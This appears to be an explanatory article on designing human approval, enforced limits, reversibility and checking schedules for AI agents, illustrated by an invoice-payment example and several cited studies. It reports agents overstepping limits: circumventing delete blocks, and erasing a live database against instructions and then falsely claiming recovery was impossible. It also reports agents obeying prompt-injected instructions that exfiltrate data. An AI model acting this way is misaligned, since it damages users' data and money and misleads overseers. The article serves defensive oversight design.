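| The AI model | 168 | It took a wrong action (130), did not follow the user's instructions (56) or obeyed an attacker's instructions hidden in a file or web page (21) |
| The software that runs the model's commands | 218 | A safeguard failed (147), or a fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| The user | 105 | The user had switched off approval (80), or the prompt did not show what the command would do (31) |

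Agents sometimes ignored instructions that users had given them. In other cases, the software had shortened a long conversation to save space, which removed the instructions from the agent's working memory. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not fix the second problem, because it would no longer have the instructions.

An enforced limit works even if the model doesn't retain or follow its instructions. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which checks the rule and refuses any action the rule forbids. For the office manager, the limit could be a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them. The agent then couldn't release a payment even if it lost track of its instructions or acted on a fake email from the "finance director".

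Enforcement fails when the program checks which tool the agent uses instead of which file it acts on. Some programming agents block their built-in file-deletion tool but still allow typed commands, which can delete the same file. If the software then blocks the usual delete command, the agent can write a short Python program to delete the file. Zhong and colleagues counted 77 reports in which commands got around a rule on built-in tools. They recommend attaching the rule to the file itself, so that it applies to any command that touches the file.

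Rules written in everyday language also have to be translated into software. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend", based on each tool's description. With a simulated "never" rule for each category, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When it passed uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11% and the unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. A user who has chosen "never delete anything" would probably expect fewer misses. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

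Zhong and colleagues' counts are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. In its guide, OpenAI likewise tells developers to put controls in the application and its environment as well as in the model's instructions. We can't use the counts to estimate how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a harmless mistake.

### Making actions reversible

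A mistake matters less if someone can undo it, so making an action reversible can remove the need to approve it beforehand. But in the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

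Zhong and colleagues propose changing the filesystem, the part of the computer that stores and retrieves files. Their version, YoloFS, works as follows:

1. The agent edits and deletes files as usual, but the software keeps the changes in a separate place and leaves the originals alone. This is called staging.
2. After each command, the software saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
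3. When the agent tries to open a file in a protected place, the software pauses and asks the user, who can also set a rule for next time.
4. At the end, the user looks over the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. In one, a program for tidying up code also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks and treated the damage as normal in the other three. When a script deleted the source code folder, for example, the agent treated this as part of deployment. The original folder was still intact because the user had not yet accepted the changes.

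On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and 99% of tasks succeeded, compared with 98% for Claude Code alone. Codex matched both results by running commands in a restricted area and asking for approval only when a command had to leave it.

A program answered the prompts in these tests, so we don't know whether real users would notice a missing folder in the final list of changes. The test projects for the destructive tasks also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. After a long job, the list could run to hundreds of files. Staging gives the user more time and better evidence, but the user still has to check the changes.

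Software can't undo emails and payments by restoring a snapshot, but it can delay them. Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. The agent could likewise schedule the invoice payments for 5 p.m. and send the manager the list at noon. This saves 40 clicks, but it treats silence as approval, so it doesn't protect a manager who spends the afternoon in meetings.

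A receipt is a notice the user gets after an action, ideally with a button to undo it. It suits small changes that stay reversible for days, such as moving paid invoices to an archive. Receipts also form a record, which 58% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted. If an action is irreversible, a receipt comes too late to prevent a mistake, though it may help prevent a repeat.

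Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts state whether and how the user can reverse the action. The prompt for deleting a file that has a backup would then look different from the prompt for deleting the only copy, and the software could keep its strongest warnings for the second case.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some effects are final, and no filesystem or countdown changes that once they have happened:

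- Someone has seen a password, a private message or confidential data.
- A recipient has read an email, or people have copied a public post.
- Money has reached an account whose owner will not return it.
- The agent has deleted the only copy of a file.
- A deadline or a dose of medicine has passed because of a wrong date.

Read-only access is less safe than commonly thought, because an agent can leak what it reads. Reading changes nothing on the computer, which may be why 98% of practitioners are more comfortable with it. But an agent that has read a password can pass it on, by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in a web page, and then the only remedy is to change the password. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Read access is low-risk when the files aren't sensitive or the agent can't send their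 contents anywhere.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what follows it. Anyone can change a supplier's bank details back, but not before the next payment has gone to the wrong account. The manager could therefore set up the invoice job like this:

| Action | Can the manager undo it? | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read files in the March invoice folder | There is nothing to undo, but the contents could leak | Allow, and block access to other folders |
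| Prepare a transfer without sending it | Yes, by deleting it | Allow |
| Move a duplicate invoice to the archive | Yes | Allow, with a receipt |
| Email a supplier about a missing order number | No, once the supplier has read it | Save as a draft and ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Never, enforced by a read-only supplier file |
| Send a transfer | Perhaps not | Ask, enforced by a bank login that cannot release payments |

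With these settings, the agent can take most of its several hundred steps without interrupting anyone. The manager still has to approve up to 40 transfers and a few emails.

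## Working out when a check is worth its cost

The office manager still has up to 40 transfers to approve, and opening the invoice behind each one takes time. A check on a single action pays for itself if it costs less than it saves on average:

> cost of the check < chance of error × chance of catching it × loss

Suppose comparing an invoice with its order takes $1 worth of the manager's time. Two of the 40 invoices are wrong, so the chance of error is 5%. If the manager catches 60% of errors and a wrong payment costs $400, the expected benefit of each check is 0.05 × 0.60 × $400 = $12, well above its $1 cost. If only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, the benefit would fall to $0.24 and the check would cost more than it saved. The check breaks even when one payment in 240 is wrong.

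A check that has no chance of catching an error has no benefit, however large the potential loss. For example, reading a prompt can't reveal that goods never arrived if the prompt doesn't show whether they did. A check is also less useful when it leads people to refuse actions they should have approved.

### How long to spend on one check

The manager can also decide how carefully to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error, if there is one, rises quickly at first and then levels off. After V minutes, that chance is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find the error.

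If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, the $1 check takes two minutes. A catch rate of 60% in two minutes implies a κ of about 2.2 minutes, which gives these figures for the whole batch:

| Time per invoice | Cost of checking | Errors caught | Expected loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $800 | $800 |
| 2 minutes | $40 | 60% | $320 | $360 |
| 6 minutes | $120 | 94% | $51 | $171 |
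| 15 minutes | $300 | 99.9% | $1 | $301 |

The two-minute check passes the test above, but a six-minute check is better. Going from six minutes to 15 costs another $180 and saves only $50. This assumes that looking longer helps, which it doesn't when the evidence isn't on the screen or the manager wouldn't recognise the error.

Lijo concludes from this model that someone who always checks for the best length of time will spend less time checking as the AI improves, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. In the model, accuracy improves only once the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time.

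These calculations depend on knowing how often the agent is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when an AI reviewer is given the wrong error rate. The reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in its instructions, the fewer lookups saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the missed errors caused 135 minutes of expected loss.

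We can't infer from that result how people would behave, but they do seem to respond to the same considerations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

It takes a lot of checking to establish that an agent is reliable enough to leave alone. If a reviewer finds no errors in n outputs, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than one payment in 240 is wrong, the manager would need about 720 correct invoices in a row, which would take 18 months at 40 a month. It would take longer if the checks missed some errors.

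### When to check during a long task

The manager approves each transfer once, but the agent takes several hundred steps to prepare them. If it opens an out-of-date supplier file at step 10, much of the later work may be wrong, and a check at the end would find the mistake only after that work was done. Checking every step could take longer than doing the job by hand. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best point between these extremes.

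They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people handled errors in the same way:

1. **Confirm.** They looked at the result and decided whether it was what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it was not, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent what had gone wrong.
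4. **Redo.** The agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 to correction. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. In three trials of a cooking game, people noticed something was wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask for a check. It uses five quantities, which can differ from step to step:

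| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Success chance | How likely the agent is to get a step right |
| Confirmation time | How long the user takes to judge whether the work so far is right |
| Diagnosis time | How long the user takes to inspect one earlier step |
| Correction time | How long the user takes to explain a mistake |
| Redo time | How long the agent takes to repeat a step |

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is the sum of three parts:

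- the time for the check itself
- the chance that every step from i to j is right, times the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step that could contain the first error, the chance that it does, times the time needed to find the error, explain it, redo the work from there to j, and then finish the task.

The program starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check after each earlier step. In one example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85–90% chance on each of the others. After a check at step 1, the program puts the next ones at steps 2, 3 and 5, so the less reliable early steps are checked one at a time, while steps 4 and 5 share a check.

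The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well and so review it from the start, that an early error spoils later steps, and that everything before a verified step is correct. The last assumption, which means that a check never misses an error, is the weakest part of the model.

### The experiment with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent that made the same kinds of mistakes real agents make. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised it on a shopping task (8 steps), an image-editing task (12 steps) and a cooking game (16 steps). They did each task twice with different content, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

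Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Nearly all of the 36-second saving must have come from the agent redoing less work, because diagnosis averaged about 22 seconds per task and fell by only 17%, or roughly four seconds, while people spent more time on confirmations. The saving helps someone who waits for the agent, but a manager who does other work in the meantime may gain nothing.

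The 13.54% saving also applies only to tasks that go wrong, because both versions of each task contained an error at the same point. At the success rates the researchers assumed (87.5–93% per step), about a third of tasks would contain no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those. Agents have also become much more reliable than that. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of a 16-step task, the model places a check at almost every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when the agent gets 99% right.

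### A simplified version

The trade-off is easier to see in a simplified version of the model that treats all steps alike and ignores the time for diagnosis and correction. Let c be the time a check takes, p the chance of an error in each step, r the time to redo a step, and k the number of steps between checks.

Each check costs c and covers k steps, so checking costs c/k per step. An error will be, on average, about halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps. This adds p·r·k/2 per step. The total is therefore

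> c/k + p·r·k/2

and it is lowest when the two parts are equal, at k = √(2c/(p·r)). If a check takes 20 seconds, the agent gets 2% of steps wrong and each step takes 10 seconds to redo, the best k is √200, or about 14.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Redoing, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 s | 0.1 s | 20.1 s |
| 7 | 2.9 s | 0.7 s | 3.6 s |
| 14 | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 2.8 s |
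| 28 | 0.7 s | 2.8 s | 3.5 s |

Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends adds only about a quarter to the total time, so rough estimates of p and r are good enough. How we value the agent's time matters more. The formula gives the agent's time and the manager's equal weight. If the manager has other things to do and values the agent's time at a tenth of their own, the best interval between checks rises from 14 steps to about 45.

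If each check catches only a quarter of errors, and the checks are independent, an error gets past three checks on average before one catches it. The agent then has to redo about 3.5k steps instead of k/2, and the best k falls to √(c/(3.5·p·r)), or about 5. The total time rises to 7.5 seconds per step.

Checks are often not independent, though. If someone misses a wrong account number because the screen doesn't show it, they will miss it at the next check too. If only a quarter of errors are visible, extra checks can't catch the rest, so the best interval rises to about 28 steps. The same catch rate of 25% can therefore be a reason to check much more often or much less often, depending on why people miss errors. A designer should find out why before adding checks.

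More frequent checks may also make people more likely to miss an error at each check. When checks are 14 steps apart, about one interval in four contains a new error, compared with about one in ten when they are five steps apart. People tend to miss rare things more often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If the extra checks lowered the catch rate from 25% to 10%, the formula would give a check every three steps, which could reduce attention further. The catch rate observed in practice is therefore a better guide than a formula that assumes a fixed rate.

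### Actions that cannot be redone

The formula doesn't work for irreversible actions because it is based on the assumption that an error leads, at worst, to some repeated work. An agent following it might send 14 payments before asking the manager whether they were right.

An irreversible action needs a check before it happens, and the calculation for a single action shows whether that check is worth making. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint after a payment or a message "records consent too late". Zhou and colleagues also suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but their model doesn't include these checks yet.

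The manager can use both methods in the invoice job. While the agent is matching invoices and preparing transfers, mistakes only waste time, so an occasional check is enough. A mistake in a transfer could cost $400, so it is worth checking a transfer before it goes out, even if that takes several minutes.

### How much reviewing people do

The best measurements of review work come from programming. A developer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer.

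The company reached this goal, but only in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviews changed as well:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
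| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for their size and author. Most of the extra work people took on went into approving pull requests without comment.

It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and the measure doesn't count code that works now but will be hard to maintain. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the old human reviews may never have caught much.

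Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on reviews. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and 56% felt more drained by reviewing than before, while 24% disagreed. Some 47% said they had become less thorough than they wanted to be, and 19% said the reverse. Only 9% of the people invited took part, so those with strong feelings about reviewing may be overrepresented. In a separate survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

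Using AI to review the code did not clearly solve the problem. Most of the people Newman and colleagues surveyed said it made their reviews better and faster, but people who used AI found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. This may be because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI for help.

### Is checking harder than doing?

Nielsen's "Review Paradox" is the claim that checking AI work is often harder than doing it oneself. In July, *2026 AI and UX Predictions* (Nielsen, 2026) added that an agent working for 16 hours produces 16 hours of output, which somebody must either trust or inspect. It argued that adding computers can increase the output but not the number of senior staff available to check it.

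The largest measurement contradicts the paradox, at least for time. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and finance. On a set of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes, about a quarter as long, to review a finished version.

AI drafts don't always save time overall, because the expert has to review each one and redo the work that fails. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than experts did the work, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's in 39% of comparisons. If an expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft is not better than their own work, the process is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the weaker GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, the process is slower than working alone, at 0.87 times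 the speed. At these review times, asking for a draft saves time only if the model's drafts are good enough more than about 28% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how much work has to be redone, since many of the losing drafts were usable or needed only small repairs. Lijo calculates that GPT-5's true speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56 times. It can't exceed 3.56 even if every draft is perfect, because the expert still spends 109 minutes reading each one. Newer models can get closer to that limit by making fewer mistakes, but people would have to review faster or review less to exceed it.

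The figures may also underestimate how long checking takes. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to assess a piece of work. Finding every error may take longer, and the study didn't measure what the graders missed. People can always review faster by being less careful. Lijo describes an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it poorly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right only 60% of the time. The time saved was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer would take less than about 47 minutes.

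Another well-known study seems to support Nielsen only in part. The research organisation METR found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 75% said they read every line. But in the sessions METR analysed on video, they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, too little to explain the whole slowdown. The result is also out of date. According to Lijo, nine returning developers were about 18% faster with AI in METR's follow-up later that year, although METR warned that the choice of participants and tasks may have distorted this figure.

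Nielsen's claim is about mental effort, which is a different measure of difficulty from time. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI code than after writing code for twice as long. Another, in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), reported spending more time on projects since adopting AI tools, but still "far less than it would take to create everything manually". These are individual opinions, but both developers could be right about their own work.

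Whether checking an action is easier than doing it probably depends on the task. The manager can compare an invoice with an order faster than they could find both documents and type in the payment. But if the agent reports that it has found the cheapest supplier, the manager may have to repeat the search to be sure. Programmers face a similar problem when they have to work out why a change exists. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes than before AI, and 26% said less often.

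*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that programmers should stop reviewing code, because reviews take up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations and AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer errors for people to find. In terms of the formula, the chance that a person catches something the AI missed has become too small to justify the cost. That may be true of routine changes, but when an error could cause a large loss, a check can be worth making even if the error is unlikely. If a faulty change could cost $1 million, a check that costs $100 and catches half of the remaining errors is worth making if more than one change in 5,000 is faulty.

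### Where the work goes when prompts disappear

Removing approval prompts saves the time people spend on them, but some of the verification moves elsewhere. Shi and DiFranzo describe four places where it can go. If the manager let the agent send payments without asking, the work might look like this:

| Stage | Work that replaces the prompts | What finding an error can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
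| Before the job | Write rules for which payments may go out, and check the supplier file | Prevent the payment |
| During the job | Watch for unusual payments and stop the agent if necessary | Prevent the remaining payments |
| After the job | Compare the bank statement with the orders | Recover some of the money |
| In a dispute | Establish what the agent did and who authorised it | Decide who bears the loss |

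Moving a check can be sensible. A rule against paying the same invoice twice takes a few minutes to write and then covers every batch. But a check is usually worth less when it happens later. If the manager can recover only half the money after a wrong payment, a check worth $12 before the transfer is worth $6 afterwards.

Companies and researchers say much more about what agents can do than about the work of checking them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Forty clearly described the agent's tools and 37 described records of its actions, but only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent before a consequential action. Four described an independent check of the results, and two explained how to repair a mistake. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have unpublished safeguards. Still, a buyer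 relying on these documents would often be unable to tell who was supposed to do the checking.

The work of checking can also move from one person to another. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot and found that the least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer changes of their own. The tool made it easier to propose code, but the most experienced developers spent time reviewing it that they would otherwise have spent writing code.

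Some teams now shift the work of checking code back to the person who created it. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated this among the most helpful changes. The researchers recommend that developers put their code through an AI review and fix any problems it finds before asking a colleague to review it.

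## Showing the reviewer what an action will do

The office manager can catch only the errors that an approval prompt reveals, however long they study it. In the invoice job, the prompt shows only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and a wrong payment can look normal in all three.

### What a prompt needs to contain

To refuse a bad action, a reviewer needs to know more than what will happen next. For one of the two wrong invoices, a fuller prompt might look like this:

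| Information | In the prompt | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Send one bank transfer of $1,240 today | A mistyped amount, or a second payment |
| Target | Account ending 4471, the same as in the supplier file | A transfer to a fraudster's account |
| Effect in plain words | The firm pays its furniture supplier for 12 chairs | A bill for something the firm doesn't use |
| What led to it | The agent matched invoice 3318 to order 907, which lists 10 chairs (links to both) | A faulty match |
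| The user's limit | "Include an invoice only if it matches a purchase order on supplier, items and price" | A payment that breaks the manager's own rule |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Not once the bank has sent the money | None directly, but it tells the manager how careful to be |

With this prompt, the manager can see that the supplier billed for 12 chairs but the firm ordered 10. The three-field version would have looked like an ordinary payment to a familiar supplier.

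Many approval prompts describe an action in technical terms that hide its effect. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, the design researcher Victor Yocco gives the example of an AI travel agent about to run "cancel_booking(id: 4A7B)", and recommends that the prompt read "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco" instead. A traveller who wanted to cancel a different flight could spot the mistake in the second version, but would have to look up the booking number to spot it in the first. Prompts that hid a command's effect also contributed to some of the file accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

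Working out what a command will do can be hard even for a programmer. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit ran the command "npm run db:push", although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The command erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. According to UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approval systems, nobody saw the exact change before it ran. A prompt that displayed only the command would not have helped much, because nothing in the command suggests deletion. The agent then told the user that recovery was impossible, which was false. A prompt should therefore use the system's own records, not the agent's description, to show what an action will do and whether anyone can undo it.

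Plain words can also leave out too much. "Publish the make-up quiz" is easy to understand, but it doesn't tell a teacher which students will get the quiz or when. The lecture's version lists the course, the quiz, the student numbers, the opening and closing times, and a code that identifies the exact questions. This leaves little doubt about what will happen, but few teachers could judge it from student numbers and a code. A good prompt would generate a readable version from the exact record, with the students' names and a link to the questions.

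Yocco also recommends showing how long the user can still undo an action and offering a way to edit the plan or take over the task. Yocco's suggested target, that users accept more than 85% of plans without editing them, is less useful for safety because people who never read the plans would easily meet it.

### When every step looks allowed

The next action can look harmless even when the prompt describes it exactly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

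The user allowed the agent to send files, approved the auditor as a recipient, and would expect a file name like that. The action breaks the user's limit only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as sending the file to a stranger, the problem is visible in the request itself.

A complete log would contain the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find the relevant step and connect it to the attachment. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make that connection for them. It follows four principles:

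1. Restate what the user asked for. The screen quotes the original limit, "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, the file and the recipient come from a record of what the agent actually did, and the software checks again if any of them change after the review.
3. Combine the steps into one consequence. Just above the buttons, the screen states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.
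4. Let the reviewer check every claim. The screen highlights the two earlier events behind the statement, which the reviewer can open, and it marks missing evidence as missing.

The screen doesn't label the action a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the limit.

To produce the statement, the software tracks which files each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the software treats it as possibly containing material from every input. This cautious rule isn't enough in the auditor's case, because a permitted file of totals also comes from raw rows. The software therefore has to take into account how the agent made the file, too.

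### What happened when people used the ledger

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers review requests from an agent. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. Each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's limit.

The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original limit and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence.

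| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Limit and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first interface to the last. Most of that fall, 22.5 points, came with the extra information. The third interface added the limit and the log together, so we can't tell which helped more.

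The benefit of better organisation is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have had no effect or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Both took about twice as long as the conventional prompt and felt more demanding.

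This means designers should first add the user's limit and the relevant history. Reorganising this information is promising and seems to save some time, but 20 people per interface were too few to show that it prevents mistakes.

The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a connection running through several steps, where I would have expected it to help most. People approved 7 of 30 of these with each interface. A single sentence may leave out too much when, for example, raw rows pass through two other files before they reach the attachment. Hossain and colleagues suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases. The ledger's advantage wasn't clearly larger for cumulative violations (people approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log) than for local ones (7 of 40 and 10 of 40), although these groups are small.

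Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, far more than in ordinary use. In the invoice job, 5% are bad. If reviewers' error rates there were still the same as in the experiment, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would cut the expected loss from $440 to about $193 per batch. The ledger would take the manager about 11 more minutes, worth roughly $6, and cause about two more false refusals. The change would be worthwhile unless a false refusal costs more than about $100.

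Overall accuracy would give the opposite impression. In the experiment it rose from 68% with the conventional prompt to 81% with the ledger, but if only 5% of requests were bad, it would fall from 89% to 85%, because reviewers would have many more legitimate requests to refuse by mistake. Reviewers' error rates would probably change too, since half the requests in the experiment were bad, which gave people good reason to stay suspicious, while the manager might see 20 good invoices before the first bad one.

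### When the summary is wrong

The people in the experiment could rely on the ledger because every statement in it was correct. In a real product, software has to work out an action's consequence before showing it to the reviewer, and may get it wrong.

Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 situations in which the agent's next action would break the user's limit. It flagged 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide in the other six. It flagged 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. That number fell to 48 when the researchers removed the record of which file came from which, and to 51 when they instead hid some of the agent's activity from the software, as might happen if an agent used an outside service that kept no records.

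A missed violation could be worse with the ledger than with a plain log, because people have less reason to look further when a summary sounds confident. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other evidence. Hossain and colleagues say that an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries is a necessary next step. Until someone runs it, we won't know whether people would open the events behind a false statement and notice the error.

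The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two agents, it blocked every action it flagged or couldn't decide on. This reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The drop was much larger when part of the record was missing, with the agents completing only 77% of legitimate tasks.

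If the software can establish that an action breaks the limit, there is little reason to ask a person. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases it can't settle, with a note of the missing evidence. The manager might then learn that the agent used a file of unknown origin, and could ask a colleague about it.

### Tying the approval to what will run

A good approval prompt does not help if the action changes after the reviewer approves it. Suppose the manager approves a transfer at noon, and before the payment goes out at 5 p.m., the agent reads an email with "updated" bank details. If the software recorded only that the manager approved invoice 3318, the money could go to the new account.

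The usual solution is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the content. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different hash. In UT Austin's design, the approval and the action go through these steps:

1. The agent prepares the complete action without carrying it out.
2. The person reviews it, and the software stores its hash with the approver's identity, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
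3. Just before the action runs, the software calculates the hash again and compares the two.
4. It also checks that the conditions behind the decision still hold, for example that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime.
5. If anything has changed, it stops and asks for a new approval.

The expiry time limits how long circumstances can change unnoticed, and the single-use number stops the agent from using one approval to make the same payment twice. The approval in the lecture's example expires after 15 minutes, which would be too short for the manager's 5 p.m. payments.

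How much one hash covers also matters. The lecture gives the example of a tool that is about to publish 120 grades when one score changes. If a single hash covers the whole list, the change cancels the approval for all 120. Separate hashes would let the teacher review only the new score. For the same reason, the manager's software should tie each approval to one transfer instead of the whole batch.

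The hash has to cover everything that determines the action's effect. If the reviewer approves only the file name report.csv, the agent can replace the file's contents afterwards, so the hash should include the contents. Even an unchanged command can do more than the reviewer expects. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that this happened in 9 of 20 runs in a project set up to test it.

### What a signed payment mandate covers

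Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to purchases. It records what the buyer authorised in signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

If the buyer is present, the merchant first signs a final checkout listing the items and prices. The buyer sees it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. This prevents the agent from displaying one purchase and submitting another. After the buyer confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface creates the two signed mandates. The merchant compares the hash in the checkout mandate with the latest version of the checkout, so a price change after the approval would stop the purchase.

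If the buyer will be absent, they approve limits in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on the merchants, the items and their quantities, the amount, the total budget, the payment method, the date, and how often the agent may pay. The agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the limits, and must reject it if there is a limit they don't recognise. The merchant can also bring the buyer back to approve the final checkout.

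| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The final checkout and payment | Limits on a future checkout and payment |
| What software verifies | The purchase is the one the buyer approved | The purchase meets every limit |
| What remains unchecked | Whether the buyer read the checkout, and whether the purchase is a good one | Whether the limits match what the buyer wanted, and whether the agent chose well within them |

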